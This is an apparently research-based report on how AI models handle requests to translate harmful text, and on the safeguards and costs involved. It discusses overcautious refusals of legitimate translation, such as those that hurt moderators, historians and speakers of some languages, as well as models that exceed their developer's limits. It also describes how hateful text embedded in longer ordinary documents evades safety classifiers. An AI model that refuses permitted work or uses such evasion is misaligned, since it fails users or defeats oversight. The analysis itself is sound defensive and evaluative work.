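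Even a clear result would not explain why models treat the two sources differently. Chu and colleagues note that current safety methods focus on suppressing harmful material from a model's own knowledge. A model that has learned to refuse harmful questions has mostly learned not to supply harmful answers from that knowledge. The "filter" is therefore probably another effect of the training examples rather than a separate mechanism.

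### Translating by design

OpenAI tells its models to translate harmful text that a user has supplied, so its newer models, at least, may do so partly because their developer wants them to. The company published the first draft of its Model Spec on 8 May 2024. It said in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) that the draft reflected documentation it already used and would serve as guidelines for the researchers and trainers who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. A written rule can affect a model's behaviour because trainers who follow it prefer the answer that translates, and the model learns from their preferences. Deliberate design and training data are therefore parts of the same explanation, and the question is whether the developer chose the examples with translation in mind.

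According to thezvi's summary, the exception for supplied text and its limit on sexual content involving minors were in place by February 2025. Under the October 2025 version, the model should also assume that the user has the right to provide the text.

OpenAI also guards against misuse outside the model. It may block particular requests or monitor accounts for unusual activity, and it argues that the model will often lack the context to judge for itself. On this view, it is acceptable for the model to translate a harmful text because other systems are meant to catch the few users who mean harm. That is reasonable for a chatbot that OpenAI runs itself. It would work less well for a model that people can download and run on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor them.

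OpenAI has since revised the Spec. Its *Model Release Notes* for the 18 August 2026 update list clearer principles on how models should interact with teenagers, guidance on false premises, a new section on capabilities and limits, and "a few other small changes". The translation rule isn't in the list. The October 2025 text remains the clearest published statement of the rule, but its wording may have changed.

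The rule can't explain most of the results in the two main studies, because most of the models came from other companies. Chu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, but those versions date from April 2024 or earlier, before the first draft appeared. OpenAI may already have had a similar internal policy, but there is no public record of one. GPT-5.2 is the only model in either study that its developer released after publishing such a rule.

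Chu and colleagues' later test put the 94 hateful texts inside longer documents and Meta's Llama Guard 2 classifier in front of every model. It allows a rough comparison of OpenAI's models before and after the rule. GPT-4 Turbo translated 65 of the texts and GPT-5.2 translated 90, a rise one would expect if OpenAI had trained GPT-5.2 to follow the rule. But Qwen3 translated 92 and Gemini 3 Pro 78, and their developers don't use OpenAI's Spec. A model can evidently reach a rate like GPT-5.2's without the rule, so the rise is only weak evidence that the rule caused it.

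A model may also fail to follow a published rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the Spec defines "how we want models to follow instructions", so it describes intended behavior. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their developers' written specifications, reports that "significant gaps remain".

*SpecEval* also notes that Anthropic trains its Claude models against a "constitution" of behavioural principles and tries to give them traits such as curiosity and thoughtfulness. Such general principles don't settle whether a model should translate a harmful text, so Claude's behaviour is more informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused some texts on safety grounds in Briakou and colleagues' study, so that version didn't treat all supplied text as exempt. Anthropic may have intended those refusals, or the model may have been over-cautious, and the refusals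 alone can't show which.

### Telling a rule from a lapse

Asking a model in a separate conversation whether a text is harmful would not always show why it translated the text. A "no" would suggest that the model had failed to recognise the harm, but a "yes" could come from a model that follows a permissive rule or from one that doesn't check texts while translating.

The rule's limits are more useful, because a model can't stay within them without reading the text. The table compares what OpenAI's October 2025 rules require with what a model would do if it never checked the texts it translated.

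| Case | Required by OpenAI's rules | Model that doesn't check the text | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | Refuse | Translates | Chu and colleagues excluded this material |
| Instructions for self-harm | Probably refuse | Translates | GPT-5.2 has a higher harmful response score than GPT-4 Turbo, but over nine tasks |
| Harmful instructions with a step missing | Translate without supplying the step | Might supply it | No direct test; GPT-5.2 added a good deal of its own when asked to extend texts |
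| A plain harmful text, from a user who announces a criminal purpose | Refuse | Would probably refuse too | No test with translation |

The last case is of limited use because ordinary safety training already teaches models to refuse openly criminal instructions. A refusal would therefore show very little about whether the model had read the text, and a translation would break OpenAI's rules whatever the reason for it.

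The ban on sexual content involving minors is the clearest limit in the rules but the hardest to test, because creating or holding such material is a serious crime in most countries. Companies can test this limit with legal safeguards that outside researchers usually lack.

The limits of OpenAI's exception for supplied text matter most in practice for self-harm. The exception overrides only the policies on restricted content, which includes hazardous information and private details about people, and sensitive content, which includes gore, hateful material and praise for violent extremism. The rule on self-harm is in a separate section on risky situations, and it forbids the model to encourage or "enable" self-harm. So a model that follows the October 2025 text closely should translate a hateful speech but not directions for self-harm. This is arguable, because translating the directions for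 a worried parent or a content moderator doesn't obviously enable self-harm.

GPT-5.2's results don't look much like this pattern. Self-harm instructions account for about a quarter of its total increase in permissiveness over GPT-4 Turbo, but the score in that category should have risen little or not at all if OpenAI's exception were the whole reason for the increase. Under the rule, models should not add disallowed content of their own, so the rise in harmful extensions is also hard to attribute to it.

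These are reasons to think GPT-5.2 was more permissive than OpenAI intended, but neither is about translation alone. The self-harm score combines all nine tasks, so most of the rise could have come from tasks other than translation. OpenAI might also have trained GPT-5.2 on an internal policy that differs from the public one.

A rule can also cause a lapse. Suppose a rule allows a model to translate nearly all harmful text, so trainers reward it for translating almost every example. The model may then learn the simpler habit of translating whatever it receives, including the few texts it should refuse. Most of its behaviour would be what the developer intended, but it would fail on the exceptions the developer cared about most. To avoid this, the developer would need to include enough of these exceptions in the training examples and test them separately.

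OpenAI has released prompts for testing how well models follow the Spec, so outside researchers can run some checks. An overall score wouldn't help much here, because a model could score well and still mishandle supplied text.

Chu and colleagues may already have most of the data for a first test. They broke down their results by category and task together, so they could compare how often GPT-5.2 translated the 225 texts with self-harm instructions and the 94 hateful ones. A much lower rate for self-harm would suggest that the model distinguishes between the two much as OpenAI's rules do. Similar rates would suggest that it doesn't distinguish between them, or that OpenAI interprets its exception more broadly than the wording implies. People would need to check a sample of the translations, because the automatic classifier may be less sensitive to hate than to self-harm. The same comparison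 for Qwen3 and Gemini 3 Pro would show whether the pattern is specific to OpenAI.

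## Checks that catch harmful text in translation, and their costs

Developers can train a model to refuse some translations, or instruct it to assess each text before translating. They can also run a safeguard classifier on the source text or the translation. All of these checks also block some translations that people need for good reasons.

### Training on harmful documents

*Cross-Task Defense* is still the clearest test of training a model to refuse work on harmful documents, although its two models, Llama 1 and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters each, are now old. The researchers collected 2,000 harmful documents and had Llama 2, running under strict safety instructions, write a refusal for each. They then mixed between 10 and 2,000 of these refusals into 20,000 harmless examples and trained the models to raise

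Σ log p(answer | harmless request) + Σ log p(refusal | task instruction, harmful document)

The first sum keeps the model helpful, and the second teaches it to refuse an ordinary task when the document is harmful.

Training a model to refuse to translate harmful text carried over only in part to other tasks. After training with 10 refusals to translate, Llama 2 still carried out four other tasks, such as summary, on 93 per cent of harmful documents. With 500 refusals, or 2.4 per cent of the training examples, the figure fell to 54 per cent, but with 2,000 it rose again to 64 per cent. Refusals to summarise carried over best, reducing Llama 2's rate on the other tasks to 38 per cent. Spreading the same number of refusals over all five tasks helped most with restoring capital letters, where Llama 2's rate on harmful documents fell from 75 to 30 per cent.

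The rate of wrong refusals depended on the model. With 500 refusals in its training, Llama 1 rejected about 30 per cent of a set of harmless documents and about 80 per cent of ordinary news articles, while Llama 2 stayed close to normal. When the refusals covered all five tasks, Llama 2 still summarised 96 per cent of the news articles, compared with 29 per cent for Llama 1. The same training can therefore cause far more wrong refusals in one model than in another, and a developer can't know how a model will respond without testing it on harmless documents too. The Llama 2 result may also understate the problem, because the researchers did not look separately at harmless documents about dangerous subjects, where wrong refusals are most likely. They also acknowledge that the mixed training failed to block many harmful documents.

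There seems to be no published test of this kind on a current model. Chu and colleagues propose training models in professional ethics, or having a model look up translators' codes of conduct before it translates, but tested neither.

For models that people download, training has one clear advantage over an instruction or a separate classifier. Its effects stay in the model, while anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the other two. That person can still undo the model's caution with further training.

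### Telling the model to assess the text first

The check that uses the fewest resources is an instruction, sent with the text, to judge it before translating. The model states its judgment, then translates or refuses. In Chu and colleagues' experiment on hateful texts, this sharply reduced harmful translations, although GPT-3.5 Turbo still judged some of the texts safe.

The check can't be better than the model's judgement. If the instruction is only to check whether a text is "harmful", the model may classify much more text as harmful than the developer would. The experiment used no harmless texts, so it couldn't reveal wrong refusals. Naming the kinds of text to refuse would probably make the results more predictable. The instruction has to come from the developer, since a user who wants a harmful translation has no reason to ask for a check.

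### Screening the text that goes in

An input classifier checks the user's request before the chatbot processes it. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a typical design, in which the classifier returns a verdict and a category of harm. The company running the chatbot can then allow the request, block it, log it, send it elsewhere or pass it to a person.

Chu and colleagues tested four such classifiers in front of their nine models, again using the 94 hateful texts and a translation request. Three were versions of Meta's Llama Guard, and the fourth was OpenAI's Moderation API. Human judges assessed the results. The table shows the percentage of the texts that GPT-5.2 translated with each classifier in place.

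| Classifier | Text on its own (%) | Text in a longer ordinary document (%) | Same document, screened in segments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5.3 | 89.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0 | 95.7 | 17.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 75.5 | 3.2 |
| Moderation API | 0 | 5.3 | 1.1 |

When the classifiers screened each text by itself, no model translated more than 5 of the 94 (5.3 per cent). Classifiers that score a document as a whole can miss a harmful passage when the rest is ordinary. Screening the documents in segments restored most of the lost effectiveness for Llama Guard 3, and the share of texts GPT-5.2 translated fell from 75.5 to 3.2 per cent. It restored much less for the original Llama Guard. When the Moderation API did the screening, no model translated more than 5.3 per cent in any condition.

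The comparison favored the Moderation API, because the researchers had built their collection from texts that it flagged. Its perfect score on the texts alone was therefore almost guaranteed, and some of its advantage on the longer documents may have the same cause. A fairer comparison would use texts that people had judged hateful without help from any of the four classifiers.

These rates also reflect two checks, since a harmful translation appears only if the classifier passes the request and the model then complies. With Llama Guard 3 screening requests, Qwen3 translated 74 of the 94 longer documents, so the classifier must have passed at least 74. Gemma and Llama 2 translated only 9 each, so their own refusals stopped most of what the classifier passed, and a weak classifier therefore matters much less when the model itself is cautious.

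Segment screening has a cost that this experiment couldn't measure, because every document contained a hateful text. If a classifier wrongly flags a share f of harmless segments, and its errors are independent, it will flag a harmless document of n segments with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

If f is 1 per cent, a document of 20 segments has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Errors probably cluster in documents on sensitive subjects, which would lower the average chance per document but concentrate the false alarms among people who work with those subjects. A segment checked on its own can also lose the context that makes it harmless. Chu and colleagues' annotators found a few responses that they could judge only from context, such as a sentence telling someone to go back to a particular region. In a novel or a witness statement, that context may be several pages away.

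Better classifiers can reduce such errors. Astroware trained HaloGuard on pairs of prompts that share a subject and much of their vocabulary but differ in purpose, to teach it to react to unsafe intent instead of alarming words. On average across seven public benchmarks, the smaller version wrongly flagged 4.3 per cent of harmless prompts and missed 9.5 per cent of harmful ones. The larger version lowered the false-alarm rate to 3.5 per cent.

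This approach works when a prompt reveals what the user wants, which a plain translation request usually doesn't. A moderator and a propagandist may paste in the same text with the same instruction, and a classifier that sees only the request has to treat them alike. To distinguish them, a company needs information from outside the request, such as who the customer is or what else the account has been used for.

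### Screening the translation that comes out

An output classifier checks the finished translation and determines whether the user sees it. It can catch text that an input classifier missed, especially in translation into English, the language in which classifiers work best.

Chu and colleagues labelled every translation with OpenAI's moderation classifier, so their main results give some idea of how an output check would perform. If they had used the classifier to block translations, it would have stopped nearly all of Qwen3's Chinese ones. This probably overstates how well an output check would work, because the classifier had already flagged the English originals and seems to miss some hate speech in Chinese.

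Chu and colleagues compared several classifiers with human labels. Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's classifier each agreed with the human labels roughly 80 per cent of the time, while the original Llama Guard and Google's Perspective API agreed less than 73 per cent of the time. An output check with 80 per cent accuracy would misjudge roughly one response in five on similar material, although Chu and colleagues don't say how many of the errors were harmful responses the classifiers missed and how many were false alarms. The classifiers do more than detect forbidden words, however. OpenAI's, for example, correctly passed a response that listed partly censored racist slurs to explain that people should avoid them.

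If the classifier waits for the whole translation, it also delays the text for the user. If it screens the text as the model writes, it has to decide before the sentence or argument is complete, and the user may read part of a harmful passage before it intervenes. HaloGuard currently screens only inputs, but Astroware plans to add output screening.

Some companies, including Microsoft, apply filters by default. Microsoft filters the OpenAI models it hosts on its Azure cloud service, except the speech recognition model Whisper, for categories including hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The same model may therefore translate a text for one customer and return nothing to another, depending on the service they use.

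### Who pays for stricter checks

Researchers don't agree on which refusals are mistakes. Chu and colleagues say that their study had no wrong refusals, because their texts were severe enough that a model should never process them. Maskey, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *SafeConstellations*, treat translation as harmless whatever the text, except for prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and they count a refusal to translate as an error. Their tests included innocent questions, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), but also harmful instructions and answers.

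By this standard, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly refused 46.7 per cent of translations. The reported percentages suggest a sample of only 45, so the true rate could be quite different. But Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, had the lowest harmful response rate in Chu and colleagues' study. Much the same behaviour therefore gave Meta's models the best score in one study and the worst in the other. A developer has to choose between these standards before it can say whether a check has improved a model.

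Content moderators need a text translated because of its severity. *Translate, then Detect* compared two ways of finding abusive posts in languages other than English, classifying the original and classifying an English translation. Where no classifier trained on similar posts was available, the best combination that used translation did better in 13 of 16 languages. If the translating model refuses, the English classifier receives an apology instead of the abusive text, and the post may stay up. Training the model further on translation raised accuracy in 11 of 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of text, but could lower it for low-resource languages. Removing refusals therefore doesn't help all moderators equally.

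The same checks also block some requests to rewrite abuse in a less harmful form. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, even the model that refused least often refused about 3 per cent of such requests.

Refusals also leave gaps in research. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), researchers had language models edit human-written posts, some of them hateful. Some models refused, so the researchers used another model to find the refusals and removed those cases to avoid distorting their results. The remaining posts are probably milder than the original set, and a study specifically of hateful posts would lose much of its material. Historians have a similar problem with filters, as Tekgürler found with the Ottoman memoir.

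News reports often describe the violence and crime that filters look for, and *MultiSlav* mentions news articles as a case where blocked translations could matter. The harm to courts is harder to document, and there seem to be no published figures on it. A court hearing a case about threats written in another language needs to know exactly what the defendant wrote. If a model silently softens a threat, the result could be worse than a refusal, because after a refusal the lawyer at least knows to find a human translator.

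Most of the requests a classifier blocks can be harmless, mainly because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 translation requests contains a harmful text, and a company uses a classifier with the smaller HaloGuard's error rates. Out of 100,000 requests, it would catch about 90 of the 100 harmful ones and block about 4,300 harmless ones, or 47 for each harmful text it caught. Everyday requests should cause far fewer false alarms than benchmarks full of borderline prompts. But even if the false-alarm rate were 0.55 per cent, the share of ordinary test sentences for which GPT-3.5 returned nothing in *MultiSlav*, the classifier would block about six harmless requests for each harmful one it caught.

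These checks may burden speakers of some languages more than others. GPT-4o refused few translations in Maskey and colleagues' tests, but its refusals were concentrated in translations into languages such as Hindi, Urdu and Nepali. People who read only those languages also tend to have fewer alternatives.

### Options short of refusal

Maskey and colleagues want a model to translate a harmful text and, where appropriate, add a caution or a note on its context. They found that Anthropic's Claude models were consistently cautious and rarely refused, so some models may already come close to this. Such a notice helps readers who don't know what they have been sent, such as someone who gets a scam message in a foreign language. It doesn't stop a person who wants the harmful text, since they can delete the notice. It can also disrupt automated moderation, where software may treat everything the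 model writes as part of the translation. A developer could avoid that by returning the notice separately.

A summary can tell a reader what a document is about without reproducing every detail. This might be enough for a parent who finds a worrying text on a child's phone, or a moderator deciding which posts to examine first, but it is no use to a court or a researcher studying the wording. Summaries are not always safe either, as the classifier flagged 40 per cent of them in Chu and colleagues' tests. The team also saw models refuse to write a story from a sexual text and then offer a summary, and counted the summary as harmful. A developer who chooses summaries would need to specify what the summaries must leave out, such as quantities and steps in a set of instructions.

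Refusing to translate only the most dangerous categories avoids most of the problems that refusals cause moderators and historians. According to thezvi's summary, OpenAI's 2025 rules came close to this by excluding only sexual content involving minors. Another developer could refuse to translate weapon instructions too. This approach depends on a classifier that reliably identifies which category a text belongs to, as well as whether it is harmful. HaloGuard's training data divides harmful material into 46 broad policies and 2,940 subcategories, but Astroware's benchmark averages don't show how accurately the classifier identifies each subcategory.

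Companies can also vary the check by customer. A company that sells translation to a moderation firm could switch off the filter for hate speech but keep the one for weapon instructions, while leaving both on for the public. It could also translate a borderline text and log the request for a person to review. That spares most users a refusal, but company staff may then read what moderators, lawyers and journalists submit, some of which is confidential.

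## Dedicated translation engines as the alternative

Someone whose chatbot refuses to translate a document can paste it into Google Translate or DeepL instead. OpenAI relies on this when it argues that a model adds little risk by translating text the user already has. On that argument, a refusal withholds only

q(chatbot) − q(best other tool that will translate the text)

where q measures how useful the translation is to the requester. The difference is small if a dedicated translation engine accepts the text, covers the language pair and translates about as well as the chatbot. If the engine falls short on any of these, the refusal may matter.

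Translation engines can also limit how much a chatbot's refusal protects third parties. A bullying guide translated into French can harm French speakers, but a chatbot's refusal doesn't protect them if the person spreading the guide would otherwise have used an engine.

The best alternative may also be a more permissive chatbot. Qwen3 translated nearly all of Chu and colleagues' texts, so someone whom Llama 3 refuses could try it. But they would need some idea of which models are permissive, whereas most people already know about Google Translate.

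### How an engine differs from a chatbot

To train a conventional engine, developers give a neural network pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages. If s is the source sentence and t its translation, they adjust the network to raise

Σ log p(t | s, target language)

over all the pairs. Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues (2022), in *No Language Left Behind*, describe a well-known example, Meta's NLLB-200, which covers 202 languages. They collected training pairs by searching the web automatically for matching sentences, and had people translate a smaller set for languages with little text.

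A conventional translation engine does not get the later training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions and to refuse. It learns from pairs of source texts and translations, which almost never match a threat with a refusal, so it gives refusals almost no probability. It also takes no instructions, so only the text could be harmful, and the engine was never trained to judge whether it is. When the engine withholds a translation, the cause is usually a separate filter the provider added.

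### The norm for engines

According to *No Language Left Behind*, a reliable general-purpose system "should be able to translate any source content adequately", explicitly including toxic language, without adding toxicity that the source lacks. The paper classes added toxicity as a catastrophic mistranslation, along with errors such as wrong names, wrong numbers and reversed meanings.

By this norm, a refusal is a failure to translate, and a softened insult is an inaccurate translation. Chu and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from a human translators' code of ethics. The two sides may have had different texts in mind. The engineers compiled lists of toxic terms for 200 languages, covering profanity, insults, hate speech, bullying and sex. "Any source content" would include a bomb-making manual, but the engineers' idea of safety was mainly about offensive words.

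Dedicated translation engines don't fully meet the second half of the norm. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, had a smaller NLLB model translate 472,991 English sentences about social groups into 164 languages. None of the English sentences contained a term from the toxicity list, but up to 5 per cent of the translations did, depending on the language. In one case, the model translated "gangly" with a Catalan insult. The rate was below 1 per cent for all but 13 languages. The researchers excluded languages with rates above 5 per cent because they judged the word lists faulty, which partly explains the maximum.

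The study measured only the toxicity that the model added, so a dropped insult would not have counted as an error. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether engines soften abusive text, which is the error that would matter most to a moderator or a court. They do show that the model translated hostile statements, since in some test sentences the speaker said they hated a particular group.

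### Evidence that engines translate harmful text

The most direct published evidence comes from a team at the chipmaker NVIDIA, which was translating English training data into Hindi to improve a Hindi chatbot. About 5 per cent of the data consisted of harmful questions and answers, which the team needed for teaching the chatbot to refuse. In July 2025 the team reported in *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* that language models often refuse to translate such material, while Google Cloud's translation service typically translates it. The team therefore used a safeguard classifier to find the harmful examples and sent them all to Google Cloud. It translated the rest with Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta.

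The researchers don't say how often Google Cloud declined a text, but their choice of it is some evidence that it rarely did. One of their two collections had about 200,000 examples, so 5 per cent of it would be around 10,000 harmful ones. If the service had refused many of these, it would have been a poor solution to the problem of refusals. The evidence covers only one language pair and one provider's paid service for developers. The free Google Translate website may have different filters.

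There seem to be no comparable published figures for DeepL. A provider's terms of use are a poor substitute because they bind the customer, and the software can still carry out a prohibited request without any check.

Researchers could run Chu and colleagues' 1,357 texts through Google Translate, DeepL and NLLB-200 and label the output with the study's classifier. This would show how much of the material a requester could get without a chatbot. It would also help check the classifier. If people confirmed that an engine had translated every text faithfully, but the classifier flagged only 90 per cent of the translations, 90 per cent would be roughly the highest rate any chatbot could score.

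### Engines that censor

Some engines do withhold translations, but mainly for political reasons. For *Lost in Translation* (2024), Ruo, Knockel and Reichert of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab tested five online translators available in China. Between September and November 2023 they entered 18,863 names and about 506,000 keywords and phrases that other Chinese products were known to censor. When a translator withheld something, they narrowed down the input until they had identified the words responsible. They found 11,634 different censorship rules.

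| Service | Rules found from names | Rules found from keywords | What the user sees | Checks the translation too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 344 | Not tested | An error message | No |
| Baidu | 3 | 131 | Line or sentence missing | Yes, same rules |
| Bing (in China) | 3 | 31 | Blank output | No |
| Tencent | 4 | 2,452 | Usually line or sentence missing | Yes, same rules |
| Youdao | 45 | 9,414 | Line or sentence missing | Yes, different rules |

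Youdao accounts for more than three quarters of the rules from the keyword list, but its figure may not be a count of rules. Some of the supposed rules were strings of repeated characters that nobody would have written deliberately, so Ruo and colleagues suspect that Youdao uses a trained classifier as well as a list. Alibaba's figure is too low because the service limited the number of requests, so the researchers could only finish testing the names. It censored far more names than any other service.

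The rules mostly concern Communist Party leaders, dissidents, the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and religious movements such as Falun Gong. In a random sample of 286 rules, only one concerned erotic material. A few others targeted drug sales or homemade explosives. Tencent also had some rules in Uyghur, generally on terms related to Islamist extremism. One of them applied to any text containing the words for "love" and "heaven", so it would probably remove lines from a lot of ordinary poetry.

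Of the five services, only Alibaba told users that it had blocked something. With the others, a reader might mistake a translation with a missing sentence for a complete one, so the omissions are harder to notice than a chatbot's refusal. Tencent also removed the rest of the text when it contained any of 15 ways of referring to Xi Jinping.

Censorship can also depend on the direction of translation. Most of the rules are for Chinese words, and Alibaba and Bing checked only the text that users entered, so they would probably censor less when translating into Chinese than out of it. Bing applied its rules only to users in China, while the four Chinese companies applied theirs to users everywhere. Baidu's translator had nearly five million users outside mainland China in April 2024.

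These engines are an exception to the general pattern, but they give little protection against the harms that chatbots are trained to refuse. The researchers started from material that other Chinese products censor, so they may have missed rules on other subjects. The lists also change, and between 4 and 5 per cent of Tencent's rules no longer worked in a second test.

### How well engines translate

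An engine that accepts every text is a full substitute for a chatbot only if its translations are about as good. In the 2025 WMT competition, the engines' translations were worse. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 systems, including 24 whose translations the organisers had collected from language models and online translation providers. For half of the 30 language pairs, professional annotators marked the errors in translations of whole documents. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won in 14 pairs, and human translations reached the top group in only six.

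Dranch (2025), one of the organisers, adds in his slides, *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, that the conventional engines, including Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex, did worse than the large language models in all the tasks. He runs a company that sells machine translation services, but he also co-wrote the official findings and knew the results well. WMT hides the engines' brand names, so the published rankings don't show how DeepL compared with Google.

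Dranch's claim probably applies only to the leading language models, since small ones can translate badly. An automatic ranking of the 2026 systems in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) put GPT 5.5 near the top and small open models such as GLM 4-9B and GPT OSS 20B near the bottom.

WMT's results are also a poor guide to how well systems translate technical text, because the test documents came from areas such as news, fiction and social media. The organisers chose these areas partly so that annotators wouldn't need specialist knowledge. In separate tests at the same event, even the best systems struggled with specialist terms in some language pairs.

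### Newer scores, including specialist text

*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its own translation models, has more recent figures and covers long, specialist texts. The team compared three commercial engines, from Microsoft, iFlytek and Volcano, with current chatbots and with its own models, which have 1.8, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Two language models scored each translation from 0 to 100 against a reference translation. The chatbots in the table were set to reason before answering.

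| System | English and 32 other languages | English and 64 lower-resource languages | WMT 2026 texts | Long specialist texts, Chinese and English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 | 89.5 | 93.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 89.2 | 92.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.6 | 94.1 | 87.1 | 91.7 |
| Hy-MT3 30B | 94.8 | 92.7 | 85.6 | 88.9 |
| Hy-MT3 7B | 93.6 | 90.4 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| Hy-MT3 1.8B | 88.2 | 77.4 | 70.6 | 76.4 |
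| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 | 66.5 | 71.1 |
| iFlytek | 87.1 | 76.7 | 60.3 | 74.0 |
| Volcano | 86.2 | 52.1 | 51.5 | 69.4 |

(The first column leaves out English and Chinese, which the team counted separately.)

On single sentences in well-resourced languages, Microsoft's engine scores 5 to 6 points below the three chatbots. The gap grows to about 15 points for lower-resource languages and to more than 20 for long specialist texts. A user who turns to the engine after a chatbot refuses therefore loses little quality on ordinary text between major languages, but could lose much more on a long technical document or a less common language.

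The choice of engine also matters for some languages. In translation between Mandarin and Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh or Cantonese, iFlytek scored 76.8 and Microsoft 55.8, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92.1. In the NLLB researchers' human evaluations, translation into English was usually better than translation out of it, though not for every language. Tencent's scores average the two directions, so they may understate how well an engine translates foreign text into English.

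There are two reasons to treat the size of these gaps with caution. Empty outputs count as zero, so an unsupported language or a text blocked by a filter lowers an engine's average more than a bad translation would. This may explain some of Volcano's low scores. The texts for WMT 2026 may also have put engines at a disadvantage. According to the announcement (Kocmi, 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task*), they would come with extra translation instructions, which a conventional engine can't follow.

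The judges are another source of uncertainty. One of them was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which, in its reasoning mode, also had the highest overall score of any system tested. With a different language model as the judge, the gaps between Microsoft's engine and GPT-6.1 Sol were about two thirds as large, but in the same order. Automatic scores have also misled before. In 2025, Tencent's WMT entry came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but did considerably worse when people judged it. The organisers had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that such rankings may favour systems that generate several translations and use an automatic score to choose one.

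Tencent didn't test Google Translate or DeepL. The NVIDIA team compared Google Cloud's translations with Llama's, but only for Hindi. A judging model kept only translations that it gave full marks on every criterion. About half of Llama's translations passed, compared with 45 per cent of Google's in one collection and 40 per cent in the other. Some of this gap may be due to bias, since the judge was also a version of Llama.

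According to the NVIDIA team, translation engines often translate line by line, so the sentences may not fit together well. They can also damage formulas, tables, code and technical abbreviations, which a language model can leave unchanged if told to. However, language models sometimes drop sentences from long texts, although the team found that larger models do this less often.

Even a good specialised model makes many mistakes. In 5,000 texts from real use, the judges found at least one mistranslation in 31.8 per cent of the translations by Tencent's 30-billion-parameter model, and a wrong or inconsistent term in 17.9 per cent. The model also did worse than much larger models on long specialist texts. Tencent attributes this to the larger models' greater knowledge of the world. A translator has to understand the subject of a technical passage to choose the right words.

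### Models that run without a provider

Google can see the text people send to its online engine, and could filter it or close a user's account. Nobody can do this with a model that runs on the user's own computer. Meta released NLLB-200 for anyone to download, including a version with only 600 million parameters. The licence forbids commercial use, but it doesn't technically prevent any use, and Meta can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

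These models are small enough for ordinary equipment. At two bytes per parameter, the 600-million-parameter version takes up about 1.2 gigabytes, and Tencent's smallest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, takes up about 3.6, or 0.9 with each parameter compressed to half a byte. Compression can reduce quality. Researchers have held a WMT competition on model compression for two years, and *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026) is subtitled "No Free Lunch at Extreme Compression".

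Tencent's smallest model outscored all three commercial engines on long specialist texts, and its 7-billion-parameter model beat them on every test in the table. On the specialist texts, GPT-6.1 Sol led Microsoft's engine by 22 points, but it led Tencent's 7-billion model by 9 and its 30-billion model by only 4. If Tencent's models will translate harmful text, a refusal by the best chatbot would withhold considerably less from people who can download and run them than the engines' scores suggest. These figures come from Tencent's own tests, however, so its models' lead over the engines may be smaller in independent tests.

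Someone who expects a provider to monitor their account also has a reason to translate offline, even if the result is slightly worse.

### Engines built on language models

The distinction between translation engines and chatbots has become less clear. Most of the teams that entered WMT in 2025 used large language models, usually by training them further for translation. Tencent's Hy-MT3 models and Alibaba's Qwen-MT are also language models. A product that looks like a conventional engine may therefore run on a model that was once trained to refuse harmful requests.

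Whether a translation engine built on a language model still refuses harmful text probably depends on how the company built it. A service that passes each text to a chatbot with an instruction to translate should refuse whatever the chatbot refuses. If the developer instead trains the chatbot on many translations, most of the refusals may disappear, as they did when researchers retrained Llama 3.1 8B. An engine built from a model that has had no safety training has no refusals to inherit.

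Tencent's tests give a rough upper limit on how often the 30-billion model refuses to translate ordinary text. The judges scored 2.2 per cent of its translations in the real-use set below 60. A refusal would presumably score that low, so the model refused at most about 110 of the 5,000 texts, and probably far fewer, since most low scores should come from bad translations. The texts covered subjects such as politics, medicine and law, but Tencent didn't choose them for being harmful, so the model might refuse more often when given threats or weapon instructions.

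Engines can inherit other behaviors from language models. Tencent reports that the previous version of its model sometimes completed or extended the source text unprompted, and that the new version no longer does. If harmful instructions were missing a step, this could be worse than a plain translation, because the model would add information that the user didn't have. The toxicity study found that conventional engines can also invent text, but they have no general knowledge of chemistry to draw on.

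Companies can also add refusals that the model itself never learned. The word lists that Ruo and colleagues found in Tencent's online translator appear to be part of the service, so someone who downloads a Tencent model would not get them. Running the same harmful and political texts through the service and the downloaded model would help distinguish added refusals from learned ones. If both used the same model and only the service withheld a text, the service's filter would be the likely cause.

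## What a translation adds for someone seeking hazardous instructions

Benchmark scores show that the best chatbots translate long technical texts better than conventional engines do. They don't show how much this matters to someone who wants to carry out the instructions in a text. For that person, uplift (what they can do with the model's help beyond what they could do with the next best tool) is a difference between two probabilities:

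uplift = P(usable text with the chatbot) − P(usable text with the next best tool)

Uplift is the requester's chance of getting a usable text with the chatbot minus their chance with the next best tool. A text is usable if the requester can read it and could follow it correctly. The next best tool is usually a dedicated translation engine, but it could be a more permissive chatbot or a human translator. If the chance of a usable text is 60 per cent with a chatbot and 55 per cent with Google Translate, the uplift is 5 percentage points, however good the chatbot's translation is. Uplift can be negative, for instance when a chatbot skips a passage without saying so and an engine would have translated it.

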